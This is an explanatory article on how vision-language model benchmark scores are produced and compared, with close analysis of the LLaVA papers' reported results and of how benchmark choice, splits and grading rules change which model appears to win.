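# Comparing reported scores of vision-language models: benchmarks, prompts, grading and independent re-evaluation

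## What is a benchmark score for a vision-language model, and how is it produced?

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Researchers also call it a multimodal LLM, MLLM, LMM or VLM. Most such models have three parts. An image encoder divides the picture into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A connector, usually a small network, converts those lists into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then processes patches and words as one sequence and writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Pixtral 12B* (Agrawal, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical model from the French company Mistral, with an encoder of 400 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), a connector of two layers and a language model of 12 billion parameters. LLaVA, a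 family of open models first released in 2023, has the same three parts.

Researchers compare vision-language models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with reference answers and a scoring rule. The score is usually the percentage of questions a model gets right. A paper that presents a new model nearly always has a table of these scores, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The table often includes both self-reported scores, which a model's developers published, and re-run scores, which someone else obtained by running the model again.

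Readers use these tables to decide which model is best, developers cite them as evidence that a model can read documents or solve mathematics problems, and people who have to pick a model for a job depend on them. In *Same Outputs, Different Scores*, Hasan and Lwowski (2026) point to medical and factory uses where images have to stay on local machines, which limits the choice to small open models. They note that on a competitive benchmark, three points often separate the first model from the fifth. Everything besides the model that determines a score is called the protocol, and many parts of the protocol can move a score by three points.

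### One chart question from start to finish

Suppose a bar chart shows how many books each of nine libraries lent in 2020. The question is "How many libraries lent more than 10,000 books?" and the reference answer is "6". This invented example resembles the questions that Masry, Do and colleagues (2022) collected for *ChartQA*. They showed real charts to crowdworkers and asked for questions that need arithmetic, logic or attention to colours and shapes.

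The evaluator first picks a split, a named part of the benchmark such as validation or test. ChartQA's test split has 1,250 questions that people wrote and 1,250 that a language model generated from written summaries of charts. The two halves differ a lot in difficulty. The developers of InternVL, another family of open models, list 73.6% for one of their models on the human-written half and 94.1% on the generated half, and report the mean, 83.8%, as its ChartQA score. Using only the generated half would leave out the library question and give this model a score about 20 points higher than using only the human-written half.

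The software then prepares the image for the encoder. Many encoders accept only small squares, typically 224 or 336 pixels a side according to Agrawal and colleagues. If the software shrinks a wide chart to 224 pixels, the axis labels may become unreadable. It can instead cut the chart into tiles and encode each one separately, which keeps the detail but takes more computation. InternVL's published commands allow up to 12 tiles for ChartQA, as well as 18 for DocVQA and 24 for TextVQA, which both require reading text. With a single tile, the same model might misread a bar of 10,400 as 9,900 and answer "5".

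The question leaves the form of the answer open, so evaluators usually add a format prompt, a sentence specifying that form. EvalScope, a harness (software that runs many models on many benchmarks), uses a ChartQA prompt that calls for "ANSWER:" followed by the answer. Agrawal and colleagues ask for step-by-step reasoning that ends in "Final Answer:" and a number without units. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) uses prompts for only the option letter on multiple-choice benchmarks and only the final value or term on open questions. It adds nothing to the yes-or-no questions of the benchmark MME. Without a format prompt, "six", "6 libraries" and "6.0" are all sensible replies to the library question, but a strict scorer will reject all three.

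EvalScope's default prompt contains no worked examples, and researchers usually call such a test zero-shot. In this usage, the label describes only the prompt, so a score can be reported as zero-shot even if the model was trained on the benchmark's own training questions. A stricter usage also rules out such training, but readers can't tell from the prompt whether a model meets that condition.

The model then generates its reply. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and a decoding rule picks one. Greedy decoding, or temperature 0, always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so one run may end in "6" and the next in "5". The evaluator also sets a maximum length for the reply. NVIDIA's settings for running the harness VLMEvalKit on a benchmark of science diagrams are temperature 0 and at most 2,048 new tokens.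 Hasan and Lwowski allow 16 tokens when they expect only a letter and up to 768 when the model reasons first. With a 16-token limit, a model that begins by describing the chart is cut off before it gives the number of libraries.

Before a program can grade a model's reply, it has to pick the final answer out of the text, a step called answer extraction. Suppose the reference answer is 6 and the model writes "The answer is 6." A person would mark that right, but if the prompt specifies "Final Answer:" and the program searches for exactly those words, it marks the reply wrong. Agrawal and colleagues saw this happen to rival models. A looser program that searches for the reference answer anywhere in the reply would accept it, but they point out that it would also accept "6000".

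Extraction can vary even within one harness. According to VLMEvalKit's *Quickstart*, the software uses a language model to extract answers if the user has entered an access key, and otherwise looks for strings such as "Yes" or "A". Extraction is harder when models write out their reasoning, because the reasoning may mention several candidate answers. In September 2025, VLMEvalKit added a way to separate the reasoning from the answer before scoring. The choice of extraction rule can change a score substantially. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) applied three rules to the same set of text-model outputs and got scores ranging from 54.59% to 90.37%.

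If extraction succeeds, the scorer compares "6.0" with the reference answer, "6". Exact match counts an answer as right only if its text is identical to the reference, so it rejects "6.0". The usual ChartQA rule allows a 5% error in numbers, so it accepts "6.0" and would also accept "6.2". That tolerance makes little sense for years, since 5% of 2008 is about 100 years, and *ChartQAPro* (2025), a harder benchmark of the same kind, requires years to match exactly. Not every score labelled ChartQA uses the usual rule. *ChartMoE* (2024) used ChartQA's questions but changed the scoring, using pattern matching to extract numbers and a different method to compare short text answers.

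Exact match also understates how often people agree. When Masry and colleagues had a second crowdworker answer each human-written question, the two answers were identical only 61% of the time. In a sample of 500 that they checked by hand, agreement was 79% when they allowed typos and variants such as "3$" for "3 dollars". *VisionPsy-Nano* (2026) gives an example with a small model, which reads a chart correctly but gets no credit because it writes "12 percent" where the reference has "12%".

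The last step is averaging, where the library question contributes a one or a zero to a mean over 2,500 questions. Many papers also average across benchmarks, which use different scales. MME awards up to 2,800 points, so *VisionPsy-Nano* divides its MME result by 2,800 before taking the mean over 17 benchmarks. InternVL's 2,192 points become 78.3 out of 100. Without this conversion, MME would dominate the average. Weighting the benchmarks equally is also a choice, and it makes a benchmark with 218 questions count as much as one with many thousands.

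### What the main benchmarks ask

The benchmarks below recur in papers on LLaVA and its successors. The form of the answer determines where scoring can go wrong. Scoring option letters depends on extracting the chosen letter from the model's response, scoring short phrases depends on the matching rule, and scoring free text depends on a judge model, a language model that grades another model's answers.

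| Benchmark | What it asks | Answer form |
|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | Everyday questions about photographs | Word or short phrase, compared with ten people's answers |
| GQA | Multi-step questions about objects, their properties and positions | Word or short phrase |
| TextVQA | Questions about text that appears in a photograph | Word or short phrase |
| ScienceQA | School science questions, about half of them with a picture | Option letter |
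| ChartQA | Reading values from charts and calculating with them | Number or short phrase |
| DocVQA | Finding information in document pages | Short phrase |
| MMBench | About 3,000 questions covering 20 abilities | Option letter, with the options in several orders |
| MME | 14 subtasks in perception and reasoning | Yes or no |
| POPE | Whether a named object is in the picture | Yes or no |
| MM-Vet | 218 questions that combine skills, such as reading text and arithmetic | Free text, for a judge model |
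| LLaVA-Bench | 60 questions about 24 varied images | Free text, for a judge model |
| MathVista | Mathematics with diagrams, charts and plots | Option letter, number or short text |
| MMMU | College-level exam questions in 30 subjects | Mostly option letter, some open answers |
| MMMU-Pro | A harder version of MMMU with more options per question | Option letter |
| RealWorldQA | Practical and spatial questions about real scenes, many seen from a car | Option letter, word or number |

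The same percentage means different things on different benchmarks. Coin flips would get about half of POPE right, while blind guessing on DocVQA would get almost nothing. MMBench makes guessing harder by repeating each question with the options in a new order. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination*, a survey by Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj (2025), reports that this procedure usually lowers the headline score by 10–20%.

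### Reproducible, comparable, valid

Readers of a score table tend to confuse three questions: whether someone else could reproduce a score, whether it can be compared with another score, and whether it measures the ability it is named after. The answer can be yes to one of these questions and no to another.

A score is reproducible if another team can run the same model under the same protocol and get the same result. This requires the full protocol, but Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj observe that many papers leave out random seeds, full prompts or the instructions given to the judge model. InternVL's developers do publish their commands and the expected output, but still warn that code versions and hardware cause small differences. Their MathVista result was 53.5% with their own code and 54.4% with VLMEvalKit. They warn of much larger differences on MM-Vet and LLaVA-Bench, because the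 two codebases use different versions of GPT-4 as the judge.

Scores for closed models can be impossible to reproduce. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested commercial models on eye charts through their consumer interfaces. The researchers could not see how each company processed the images, what hidden instructions it added, how it sampled the replies or which version of the model answered, so nobody outside the companies can repeat that test exactly.

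Two scores are comparable if their protocols are similar enough that any difference between the scores comes from the models. Scores can be reproducible without being comparable. Hasan and Lwowski stored the replies of Mistral's Pixtral 12B to 1,670 questions from MMAD, a benchmark on industrial defects, and scored them twice. Pixtral got 65.6% when the scorer assigned each unreadable reply to the option with the most similar spelling, and 44.4% when it marked those replies wrong. Anyone with the files can reproduce both numbers exactly, but it would be a mistake to compare one model's score under the first rule with another's under the second. Three other models, which answered with clear option letters, scored the same under both rules. Hasan and Lwowski also found no robust change in the order of the models when they applied the same rule to all of them, which suggests that mixing rules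 within one table is the greater danger to a ranking.

Tables assembled from several papers usually mix scores from different evaluation setups. In *LMMs-Eval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) give the example of one team that counts an answer as right if the model assigns the correct option the highest probability, while another requires the model to write the correct letter. They think no setup is best, but that a comparison has to use the same one throughout. Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj write that "Cross-paper numbers are rarely strictly comparable" because prompts, decoding, graders and sometimes tools differ. They advise readers to treat such comparisons as broad trends, not precise rankings. Even a benchmark and its successor can differ in ways that neither paper mentions. Hasan and Lwowski read the code and found that MMMU's scorer searches the whole reply for an answer, while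 MMMU-Pro's searches only after the last "Answer:". A model's lower score on MMMU-Pro may therefore be partly due to the scorer as well as to harder questions.

Validity is the hardest of the three to establish. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were capabilities. One basic check is whether a benchmark agrees with others meant to measure something similar. Among the language-model benchmark papers that *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed, 160 made this comparison and 294 did not.

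Even under a shared protocol, a score may not reflect a model's visual ability. Zhang and colleagues ran many models through one pipeline and reported 55.8% on RealWorldQA for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 1.7% for Qwen-VL-Chat. Yet on MME, Qwen-VL-Chat scored slightly higher, with 1,891 points to 1,859. Many RealWorldQA questions offer a short list of options, so random guessing would score well above 1.7%. The low score is almost certainly the result of answers in the wrong form, and it is very weak evidence of how well the model interprets images.

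The error can also raise a model's score. Hasan and Lwowski had annotators check 110 of the unreadable MMAD replies and found that the models had committed to an option in only 23% of them, but the closest-spelling rule marked 72% correct. One of those replies was "The object is a nail", in answer to a question about whether a part was defective. The scorer matched it to "Yes", which happened to be the right answer.

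## What did the LLaVA papers claim, and what did their numbers measure?

The main claims of the two 2023 LLaVA papers were a score of 85.1% relative to GPT-4, a record 92.53% on ScienceQA, and the best results on 11 of 12 benchmarks. Each claim is true as the developers defined it. But the definitions are often several pages away from the numbers, and people who repeat the numbers tend to leave out the definitions.

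In the earlier paper, *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) connected an existing image encoder to Vicuna, an open language model. They then trained the combination on 158,000 example requests and replies about photographs, a step called instruction tuning. GPT-4 wrote the examples. The version they used accepted only text, so for each photograph they gave it captions and boxes (the names of objects with their coordinates) from COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs. From these, GPT-4 wrote conversations about the picture, detailed descriptions, and "complex reasoning" exercises, such as explaining what challenges a group of people loading luggage into a car might face. They then used the same procedure to write a test.

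### The 85.1% relative score

LLaVA-Bench has two versions. The 85.1% comes from the COCO version, while most later papers use the other, which has 60 questions. For the COCO version, the developers picked 30 COCO photographs at random and generated a conversation question, a description request and a reasoning question for each, 90 in all. LLaVA answered from the photographs, while text-only GPT-4 wrote the reference answers from the captions and bounding boxes. Text-only GPT-4 then received each question with the written description of the image and both answers, and rated each answer from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail.

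The paper prints no formula, but a relative score of this kind is a ratio of average ratings:

relative score = 100 × (average rating of the model's answers) ÷ (average rating of the reference answers)

LLaVA scored 83.1% on conversation, 75.3% on description and 96.5% on reasoning. There were 30 questions of each kind, so averaging the ratios for individual questions would give an overall score of 85.0%. The developers therefore seem to have divided one overall average by the other.

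Suppose there are three questions, and the judge gives the reference answers 9, 8 and 8 and the model's answers 8, 9 and 4. The reference averages 8.33 and the model averages 7, so the relative score is 84%. If the 4 went to a fluent answer about the wrong object, a right-or-wrong scorer would give the model two out of three, or 67%. The relative score is higher because the wrong answer still gets half the reference's rating, and the 9 offsets part of the loss. Even a model that gets everything wrong can't score zero, because the lowest rating is 1. A model average of 4.2 and a reference average of 5 would also produce 84%, so the ratio alone doesn't show whether the answers were good.

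The more serious problem is that GPT-4 was used in both training and evaluation. The developers trained LLaVA to reproduce what GPT-4 writes from captions and bounding boxes, and tested it on questions that GPT-4 had written in the same way. GPT-4 then graded LLaVA's answers alongside its own. So the 85.1% mostly measures how well LLaVA learned to imitate the answers GPT-4 gives from a written description of an image, as graded by GPT-4.

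That is a sensible thing to measure when choosing training data, which is how Liu and colleagues used this test. The model scored 21.5% without instruction tuning, 73.8% when tuned on only the conversation examples, and 85.1% when tuned on all the data. All three scores come from the same test and judge, and the differences are large.

The score is much weaker evidence about vision, because the judge never saw the images. If LLaVA mentioned a poster that no caption or box included, the judge could not confirm whether the poster was there. The scores by question type also support this reading. LLaVA nearly matched the reference on reasoning, where general knowledge can supply much of the answer, and did worst on description, where the answer depends on details of the image.

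The abstract includes the words "relative score" and "synthetic", but leaves out that the reference model worked from captions. It also mentions "multimodal GPT-4", which does accept images, shortly before the score. A reader could easily conclude that LLaVA had 85% of that model's ability, which the developers never measured. They compared LLaVA with multimodal GPT-4 only on a few examples from OpenAI's report, including a photograph of a man ironing clothes on the back of a taxi. *Multimodal Foundation Models* (2023), a survey that the LLaVA developer Chunyuan Li co-wrote, still found "a clear large gap" between open models and multimodal GPT-4 in abilities such as visual reasoning.

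Ghosh, Acharya and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Frontier of Vision-Language Models*, are careful to keep the words "relative" and "synthetic" when they repeat the abstract's phrase. *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (2024) is less careful about a successor, LLaVA-RLHF, which it credits with a "94% performance level of GPT-4" on LLaVA-Bench. That wording presents a ratio of two ratings as a measure of the model's capability.

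### The 60 questions "In the Wild"

The developers also built a harder version, LLaVA-Bench (In-the-Wild), and to their credit published LLaVA's much lower score on it. They collected 24 varied images, including memes, paintings and sketches, wrote a detailed description of each by hand, and chose 60 questions. LLaVA's relative score was 67.3, with a standard deviation of 2.0 over three runs. Two other open models, BLIP-2 and OpenFlamingo, scored 38.1 and 19.1.

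The same model scored 18 points lower when the images and questions came from outside the training pipeline. Some of that drop may be due to the handwritten descriptions, which gave the reference GPT-4 much more information than COCO captions do and probably made its answers harder to match.

Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4 grade one fixed set of LLaVA's answers three times and got 66.7 ± 0.3. Most of the variation between runs therefore came from LLaVA's answers rather than the judge. This shows that the judge was consistent, but not that its grades were accurate. LLaVA's scores on description requests varied most between runs, with a standard deviation of 6.3 points.

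The paper also reports failures. In one example, LLaVA was shown an open fridge with yogurt and a box of strawberries, and it wrongly answered yes when asked whether the fridge contained strawberry-flavoured yogurt. A follow-up on larger LLaVA models, *An Empirical Study of Scaling Instruct-Tuned Large Multimodal Models* (2023), acknowledges that LLaVA-Bench is small and that its comparison "might not be statistically significant".

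In *Grounded or Guessing?*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) put the same 60 questions to five newer models and had a language model mark each answer right or wrong. The models got between 25.0% and 51.7% right. These scores aren't comparable with the 67.3% for the LLaVA of 2023, mainly because Khanmohammadi and colleagues counted correct answers, whereas the LLaVA developers calculated a relative score by dividing one average rating by another. Khanmohammadi and colleagues also used a different judge and limited answers to 64 tokens, which leaves little room to describe a photo in detail.

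### ScienceQA: 90.92%, 92.53% and 71.6%

ScienceQA scores are accuracies on multiple-choice questions. The benchmark has 12,726 training questions and 4,241 test questions. Liu and colleagues trained a separate copy of LLaVA on the training questions for 12 epochs (complete passes). The model with a ScienceQA score is therefore different from the chatbot that scored 85.1%, although the paper calls both LLaVA.

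This copy wrote out its reasoning, chose an option, and got 90.92% right. The best earlier system, Multimodal-CoT, got 91.68% right, which is about 32 more questions than LLaVA alone.

The record of 92.53% came from combining LLaVA with text-only GPT-4, which scored 82.69% by itself when given two worked examples. GPT-4 had no access to the pictures and often returned a message that it lacked context instead of an answer. The developers first tried using LLaVA's answer whenever GPT-4 gave none, which produced 90.97%, almost the same as LLaVA alone. They set the record with a second rule, showing GPT-4 both answers whenever the two models disagreed and prompting it for a final one.

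One example is a question about whether a rocking chair is made of wood or silk. LLaVA, which had the picture, replied that the legs were wood and the seat and back were silk, and chose silk. GPT-4 chose wood because rocking chairs are usually made of it, and kept that answer after being shown LLaVA's. "Visual Instruction Tuning" explains that some ScienceQA questions come with an image but don't need it. The results by question type support this, since combining the two models raised accuracy more on questions with no context at all (from 90.66% to 93.52%) than on questions with an image (from 88.00% to 88.99%). On image questions the combination beat Multimodal-CoT by only 0.19 points, so its record overall score is little evidence of progress in vision.

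The results table clearly separates numbers taken from the literature from the developers' own runs, and has separate rows for LLaVA alone and for each combination. The abstract also credits the "synergy of LLaVA and GPT-4". But the paper's conclusion credits LLaVA with the new record and doesn't mention GPT-4. *LLaMA-Excitor* (2024) later described LLaVA as the current state of the art on ScienceQA and listed its score as 90.92%, which had never been the record. *SCITUNE* (2023) copied the rows separately, so its readers can see that Multimodal-CoT scored between LLaVA alone and LLaVA with GPT-4.

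LLaVA-1.5, which many of the same researchers presented later in 2023, scored much lower than the earlier LLaVA on the school science questions in ScienceQA, but it was trained and tested differently. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports 66.8% for the 7-billion-parameter version and 71.6% for the 13-billion-parameter version. These scores cover only the questions with an image, and the model's training data did not include ScienceQA. The format prompt also asked for the option letter directly, without the reasoning that the earlier model had learned to write first.

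| Score | System | Training on ScienceQA | Test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90.92% | LLaVA, 13 billion | 12 epochs | All |
| 92.53% | The same model with text-only GPT-4 | 12 epochs for LLaVA, two examples for GPT-4 | All |
| 88.00% | LLaVA, 13 billion | 12 epochs | With an image |
| 71.6% | LLaVA-1.5, 13 billion | None | With an image |
| 66.8% | LLaVA-1.5, 7 billion | None | With an image |

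On the same kind of question, the gap between the two 13-billion models is 16 points, not 19. LLaVA had been trained for ScienceQA and LLaVA-1.5 had not, so the gap is not evidence that LLaVA-1.5 was a worse model. But Ghosh and colleagues put 90.92 and 71.6 in a single ScienceQA column, which makes it look worse. Their LLaVA-Bench column can mislead in a similar way. It lists 81.9 for LLaVA and 63.4 for the smaller LLaVA-1.5, and only a small "w" beside the 63.4 shows that it comes from the In-the-Wild questions.

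### State of the art on 11 of 12 benchmarks

For LLaVA-1.5, the developers replaced the single-layer connector with a two-layer one, increased the image size to 336 pixels a side, and added training questions from academic datasets, along with prompts that specify the answer format. The 13-billion-parameter version scored higher than the other models they compared it with on 11 of 12 benchmarks. The exception was TextVQA, where it scored 61.3% and Alibaba's Qwen-VL scored 63.8%.

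"State of the art" here means the highest number in that table. The table compares LLaVA with BLIP-2, InstructBLIP, Shikra, IDEFICS and Qwen-VL, in several sizes and versions, and many of their cells are empty. Of these, only BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP have scores on POPE, MM-Vet and LLaVA-Bench. On POPE, LLaVA scored 85.9 and the best of the other models scored 85.3. GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, appears in the paper's example conversations but not in the table. A later version of the paper claims "the best overall performance on 12 benchmarks", which is harder to check because the paper doesn't define "overall".

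According to the caption, the asterisks on the VQAv2 and GQA scores mean that the model saw training images from these datasets during training. It also saw questions and answers, since the training mix lists 83,000 examples from VQAv2 and 72,000 from GQA. This is legitimate, because both benchmarks provide training questions for this purpose and keep the test questions separate. Qwen-VL's scores on them have asterisks too. But because of this training, the scores measure how well the model answers a type of question it has practiced.

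Liu and colleagues published results that can be used to estimate the effect of that practice. They built up the 7-billion-parameter model one change at a time and tested it after each step. With VQAv2 in the training data, it scored 47.0% on GQA. Five further changes, including the new connector, more datasets and larger images, raised the score to 51.4%. Adding GQA's own training questions then raised it to 62.0%.

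That step was worth 10.6 points, more than twice as much as the five changes before it. The model probably learned mainly how GQA's questions are phrased and which words its answers use, because its other scores barely moved. MM-Vet went from 30.3 to 30.7, and MME from 1,450 to 1,469 (perception questions only, in this paper). The developers describe GQA as an additional source of visual knowledge, but learning much about images in general should have raised those scores too.

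The jump from 51.4% to 62.0% also changes the order of the models in the GQA column. At 51.4%, the smaller LLaVA-1.5 would have been about two points ahead of the InstructBLIP of the same size, which has no asterisk, and eight behind Qwen-VL, which has one. At 62.0%, it leads both. The comparison with Qwen-VL is fairer because both models were trained on GQA data, though an asterisk doesn't show how much.

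The same step-by-step table shows that adding VQAv2 raised the model's MME score from 502.8 to 1,197.0, slightly below InstructBLIP's 1,212.8. The model passed InstructBLIP only after the developers added the format prompt. The paper's text wrongly attributes the full rise to 1,323.8, which is 111 points above InstructBLIP, to "merely including" VQAv2.

LLaVA-1.5 lost only to Qwen-VL, on TextVQA. The first version of the paper gives Qwen-VL's score no asterisk, but Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2023) added one when they reproduced the comparison in *SVIT*, indicating that Qwen-VL had seen TextVQA's training images. LLaVA-1.5 also had help, from software that read the text in the picture.

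The GQA scores of 62.0 and 63.3 appear without their asterisks in the survey by Ghosh and colleagues and in *List Items One by One* (2024). The omission does little harm to the comparison in *List Items One by One*, because the table compares LLaVA-1.5 with a model that had the same training data plus some extra. It misleads only readers who use the number elsewhere. More seriously, *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks* (2025) credits LLaVA with strong "zero-shot VQAv2" performance, but the original LLaVA paper contains no VQAv2 score, and LLaVA-1.5 was trained on VQAv2.

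Copying a table well is not difficult. Zhao and colleagues, for example, kept the asterisks, named the split for most of the benchmarks, listed MME's perception and cognition scores separately, and marked the results they got by running LLaVA-1.5 themselves.

Zhao and colleagues also kept LLaVA-1.5's design and amount of training data but replaced the 158,000 GPT-4 examples with their own, which they selected partly by matching them to concepts from MME and MMBench. The new model gained 34.5 points on MME perception and about one on MMBench, and lost 1.6 on ScienceQA and half a point on TextVQA. Small gains on GQA and VQAv2 suggest that the new data also helped beyond the two targeted benchmarks. The paper describes the selection openly, but no asterisk or other symbol in its table marks MME and MMBench as benchmarks used to choose the training data.

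### LLaVA-1.5 as a baseline

LLaVA-1.5's developers used only public training data, listed the format prompt for every benchmark, and finished training in about a day on eight GPUs. In the later version of the paper, they add that they used greedy decoding so that others could reproduce the results. This openness has kept the model in use long after better ones appeared. *DeepInsert* (2025) uses it as a testbed because it is popular and its training code and data are open. *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (2026) includes it because its training is reproducible and its data are public. Researchers can test one change by retraining the whole model with and without it, which gives much better evidence than comparing two unrelated models.

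Papers still treat LLaVA's published scores as the mark to beat. *Directed-Tokens* (2025) calls LLaVA-1.5 the previous state of the art, and reports 77.3% on ScienceQA and 65.4% on TextVQA, compared with 71.6% and 61.3% for LLaVA-1.5. Both models use the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna, so the comparison is informative about the new method, but it doesn't show how the new model ranks among those of 2025.

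The size of a reported gain can also depend on which published baseline score a paper copies. The first version of the LLaVA-1.5 paper gives the larger model a relative score of 70.7 on the In-the-Wild questions. The later version gives 72.5, and *Enhancing Visual-Language Modality Alignment in Large Vision Language Models via Self-Improvement* (2024) lists 66.5. *List Items One by One* reports 75.3 for its own model and compares it with the 70.7, a gain of 4.6 points. The gain would be 2.8 points against 72.5 and 8.8 against 66.5.

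LLaVA models have since moved largely to other benchmarks. *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025), which used the default prompts of the evaluation harness LMMs-Eval, reports that its larger model beat Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 18 of 27 benchmarks. Its list includes SEED-Bench, one of the 12 benchmarks in the LLaVA-1.5 comparison, but not GQA, ScienceQA or LLaVA-Bench.

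## Why do papers report different benchmarks, and can the choice change which model wins?

LLaVA-1.5 had the top score on 11 of the 12 benchmarks in its developers' comparison, but none of the 12 focuses on charts or document pages. When Zhang and colleagues later ran several models through one pipeline, the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 scored 18.2% on ChartQA, and Qwen-VL-Chat, the conversational version of Qwen-VL, scored 60.1%. On DocVQA the scores were 30.3% and 66.3%, so anyone who needed a model to read invoices would have been better off with Qwen-VL. Both benchmarks existed when the LLaVA-1.5 paper came out. If the paper had included them, LLaVA-1.5 would probably have led on 11 of 14 benchmarks.

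### How developers choose

Developers of vision-language models don't agree on which benchmarks matter most. Stevens, who worked on MMMU, came to this conclusion in *On Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models* after collecting the scores that developers had published for small models, mostly of 8 billion parameters or fewer. He found that they reported a mixture of short-answer tests such as VQAv2 and ChartQA, small curated sets such as RealWorldQA, and tests of perception and hallucination such as MME and POPE, whereas developers of text-only models tend to report the same kinds of coding, reasoning and mathematics tests.

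Three model reports from the second half of 2025 have thirteen benchmarks in common. The main table of Alibaba's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) has 66 rows, and that of *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* has 27. *InternVL3.5* (2025) compares models overall on 35 benchmarks and has further tables by subject. The table below shows ten of the shared benchmarks and some that at least one team left out. Its last column is for the OpenVLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that, according to *VLMEvalKit* (2024), averages scores on a fixed list of eight benchmarks.

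AI2D contains questions about school science diagrams, and CharXiv contains questions about charts from scientific papers. OCRBench tests how well a model reads text in images. MMStar consists of multiple-choice questions that people selected because answering them requires the image. HallusionBench tests whether illusions and misleading pictures cause the model to answer incorrectly.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-VL | InternVL3.5 | LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 | OpenVLM Leaderboard |
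|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | Yes | Validation | Validation | Validation |
| MathVista | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| MMStar | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OCRBench | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| MMBench | English, Chinese | English | English, Chinese | Mean of both |
| AI2D | With mask | With and without mask | With and without mask | Yes |
| ChartQA | Test | Test | Yes | No |
| DocVQA | Test | Test | Yes | No |
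| CharXiv | Both question types | Both question types | Descriptive only | No |
| RealWorldQA | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| HallusionBench | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| MM-Vet | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| MMMU-Pro | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| TextVQA | No | Validation | No | No |
| ScienceQA | No | No | Yes | No |
| GQA | No | No | No | No |

The InternVL3.5 column includes benchmarks from the paper's overall comparison and from its separate tables on reasoning, documents and real-world images. Only *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* still reports ScienceQA, in its results table but not in its written list of benchmarks.

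Papers report different benchmarks partly because their models have different abilities. Alibaba expanded Qwen3-VL's support from 10 to 39 languages besides English and Chinese, and made its own test of reading text in them. Qwen3-VL scored above 70% in 32 of the languages, but the report gives no other model's results on this test, so the scores can't be used to compare models. Benchmarks that require boxes around objects only suit models that can produce them, and the Qwen3-VL table leaves several of these scores blank for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

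A team's choice of evaluation software probably also affects which benchmarks it reports. The InternVL team ran most of its tests with VLMEvalKit, while the LLaVA team used LMMs-Eval. Running a benchmark that the software already supports takes little more than adding its name to a command, whereas any other benchmark needs new code.

### Two benchmarks, two winners

LLaVA-NeXT, the successor to LLaVA-1.5, comes in versions with different language models. Zhang and colleagues tested two versions of about the same size, one with Vicuna and one with a Mistral model.

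| Benchmark | With Vicuna, 7 billion | With Mistral, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| AI2D | 66.6 | 60.8 |
| ChartQA | 54.8 | 38.8 |
| DocVQA | 74.4 | 72.2 |
| LLaVA-Bench (In-the-Wild) | 72.3 | 71.7 |
| MathVista | 34.4 | 37.4 |
| MME (points out of 2,800) | 1,841.8 | 1,823.4 |
| MMMU | 35.1 | 33.4 |
| RealWorldQA | 57.8 | 59.3 |

On AI2D and ChartQA, the Vicuna version averages 60.7 and the Mistral version 49.8. On MathVista and RealWorldQA, the Mistral version leads with an average of 48.4 to 46.1. If a paper reported only one of these pairs, the choice of pair would determine which model won, even though all the scores are correct and come from the same evaluators using the same software.

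The eight benchmarks form 28 pairs. With MME converted to a 100-point scale, the Vicuna version has the higher average in 21 pairs and the Mistral version in 7. A misleading pair is therefore easy to find, since one chosen at random would reverse the overall result one time in four.

Vicuna leads by an average of 2.8 points across all eight benchmarks, but ChartQA alone accounts for 2.0 of those points. Vicuna is the better choice for charts, but its average lead on the other seven benchmarks is only 0.9 points, which is weak evidence that it is the better model in general.

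### One name, several tests

Two papers that list the same benchmark may have used different questions from it. Benchmark creators often keep the test answers private, so developers have to submit their model's replies to a server for scoring. Validation answers are usually public, so the validation questions are quicker to use. *Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* (2026) uses DocVQA's 5,349 validation questions, while the Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 teams used the 5,188 test questions. For InfoVQA, which asks about infographics, *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) uses the 2,801 validation questions, while the Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 teams used the test questions.

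These particular mismatches may make little difference. In its developers' own results, InternVL 1.5 scored 90.5 on the DocVQA validation split and 90.9 on the test split, and 72.4 and 72.5 on the same splits of InfoVQA. The gap was larger on MMBench, where it scored 80.8 on the English development split and 82.2 on the test split. The gaps could be larger for other models, but these results make it unlikely that a mismatch of this kind explains a ten-point difference.

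The language version of a benchmark can change which model wins. In the Qwen3-VL report, GPT-5 with high reasoning effort beats Claude Opus 4.1 in thinking mode by 83.8 to 79.4 on the English version of MMBench, but Claude wins by 84.9 to 83.5 on the Chinese version. The OpenVLM Leaderboard averages the English and Chinese scores, so its MMBench figure isn't comparable with a score for English alone.

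AI2D also has two versions, the harder of which masks text labels in the diagram. InternVL3.5's 8-billion-parameter model scored 84.0 with the masks and 92.8 without. The same results table lists only an unmasked score for the open model Molmo-7B-D (93.2) and only a masked score for Qwen2.5-VL-7B (83.9). Copying both into a single AI2D column would put Molmo nine points ahead. But *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* reports 93.4 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B without the masks, so the two models are about level.

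CharXiv has descriptive questions, such as what an axis label says, and reasoning questions, which are much harder. The largest Qwen3-VL model, in its non-thinking version, scored 89.4 on the descriptive questions and 62.1 on the reasoning ones. The LLaVA team reports scores only for the descriptive questions and marks them with a small "DQ", which is easy to leave out when copying the scores.

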